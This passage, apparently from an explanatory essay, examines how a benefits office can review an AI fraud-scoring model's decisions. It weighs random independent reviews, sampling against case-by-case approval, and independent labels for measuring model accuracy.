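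In return, the office has a good chance of discovering that the model underrates new tenancies, provided that officers recognise the fraud when they see it. If it then directs the queue and the officers' own choices to the right claims, those 390 reviews could cover all 250 claims with signs of an undeclared job, which include 130 frauds, and 140 tenancy claims, which include about 28. That makes 158 frauds a month, only eight more than the original 500 reviews found, so the office would need about two and a half years to make up for the first year's losses. If tenancy fraud doubled, the office would find 26 more a month than with the original reviews and catch up in about nine months.

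Judged on fraud alone, then, the redesign protects against a weak model, and it may not be worthwhile if the model is already good. It also protects claimants in ways these figures don't measure. An officer who reads the file before seeing a high score is more likely to notice an innocent explanation, and the open question gives officers a place to report an underpayment. An office that can't accept the initial loss could start with the 50 random claims, which take only a tenth of its time.

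### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Giving human judgement more weight can make decisions worse. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the AI alone was more accurate than either group of radiologists. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 87%, compared with 82% for doctors who answered before seeing its analysis, though that gap may be due to chance. If a model is right more often than officers, letting them overrule it whenever they like could harm honest claimants.

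This is a good argument against having people decide every case, but not against having them judge some cases independently. Suppose an AI would decide 94% of 10,000 cases correctly and people would decide 90% correctly. The AI would make 600 errors and people would make 1,000. But suppose 200 of the AI's errors fall in a group of 500 unusual cases, where people would make only 75. Sending just those 500 cases to people would reduce the total from 600 errors to 475.

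The office first has to find that group. If people independently judge 500 cases picked at random, about 25 will belong to it, and the AI will be wrong on about ten of those. The AI's decision can stand while the office investigates the disagreements, so a less accurate reviewer doesn't make the outcomes worse. A disagreement doesn't show who is right, so someone still has to phone the landlord or get the missing record.

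Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, checking a sample of an AI's actions will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Nobody has yet tested this directly, but the experiments on approval prompts and rare errors make it plausible. Sampling suits decisions that the office can reverse. If wrongly stopping a payment could leave a family homeless before anyone corrects the mistake, a person should still check the decision before the payment stops.

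An office also needs independent judgements to know whether the AI is better than its reviewers. Fogliato and colleagues could tell that the AI outperformed the radiologists because 10 to 13 other experts had independently labelled each image. If a benefits office's only labels come from officers who saw the model's score first, the model will seem more accurate than it is, because officers will have copied some of its errors.

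Some errors will be too hard for any officer to recognise, even without the AI's influence. The office then needs evidence that doesn't depend on an officer's judgement, such as tax records that arrive a year later or a landlord's confirmation that a tenant exists.
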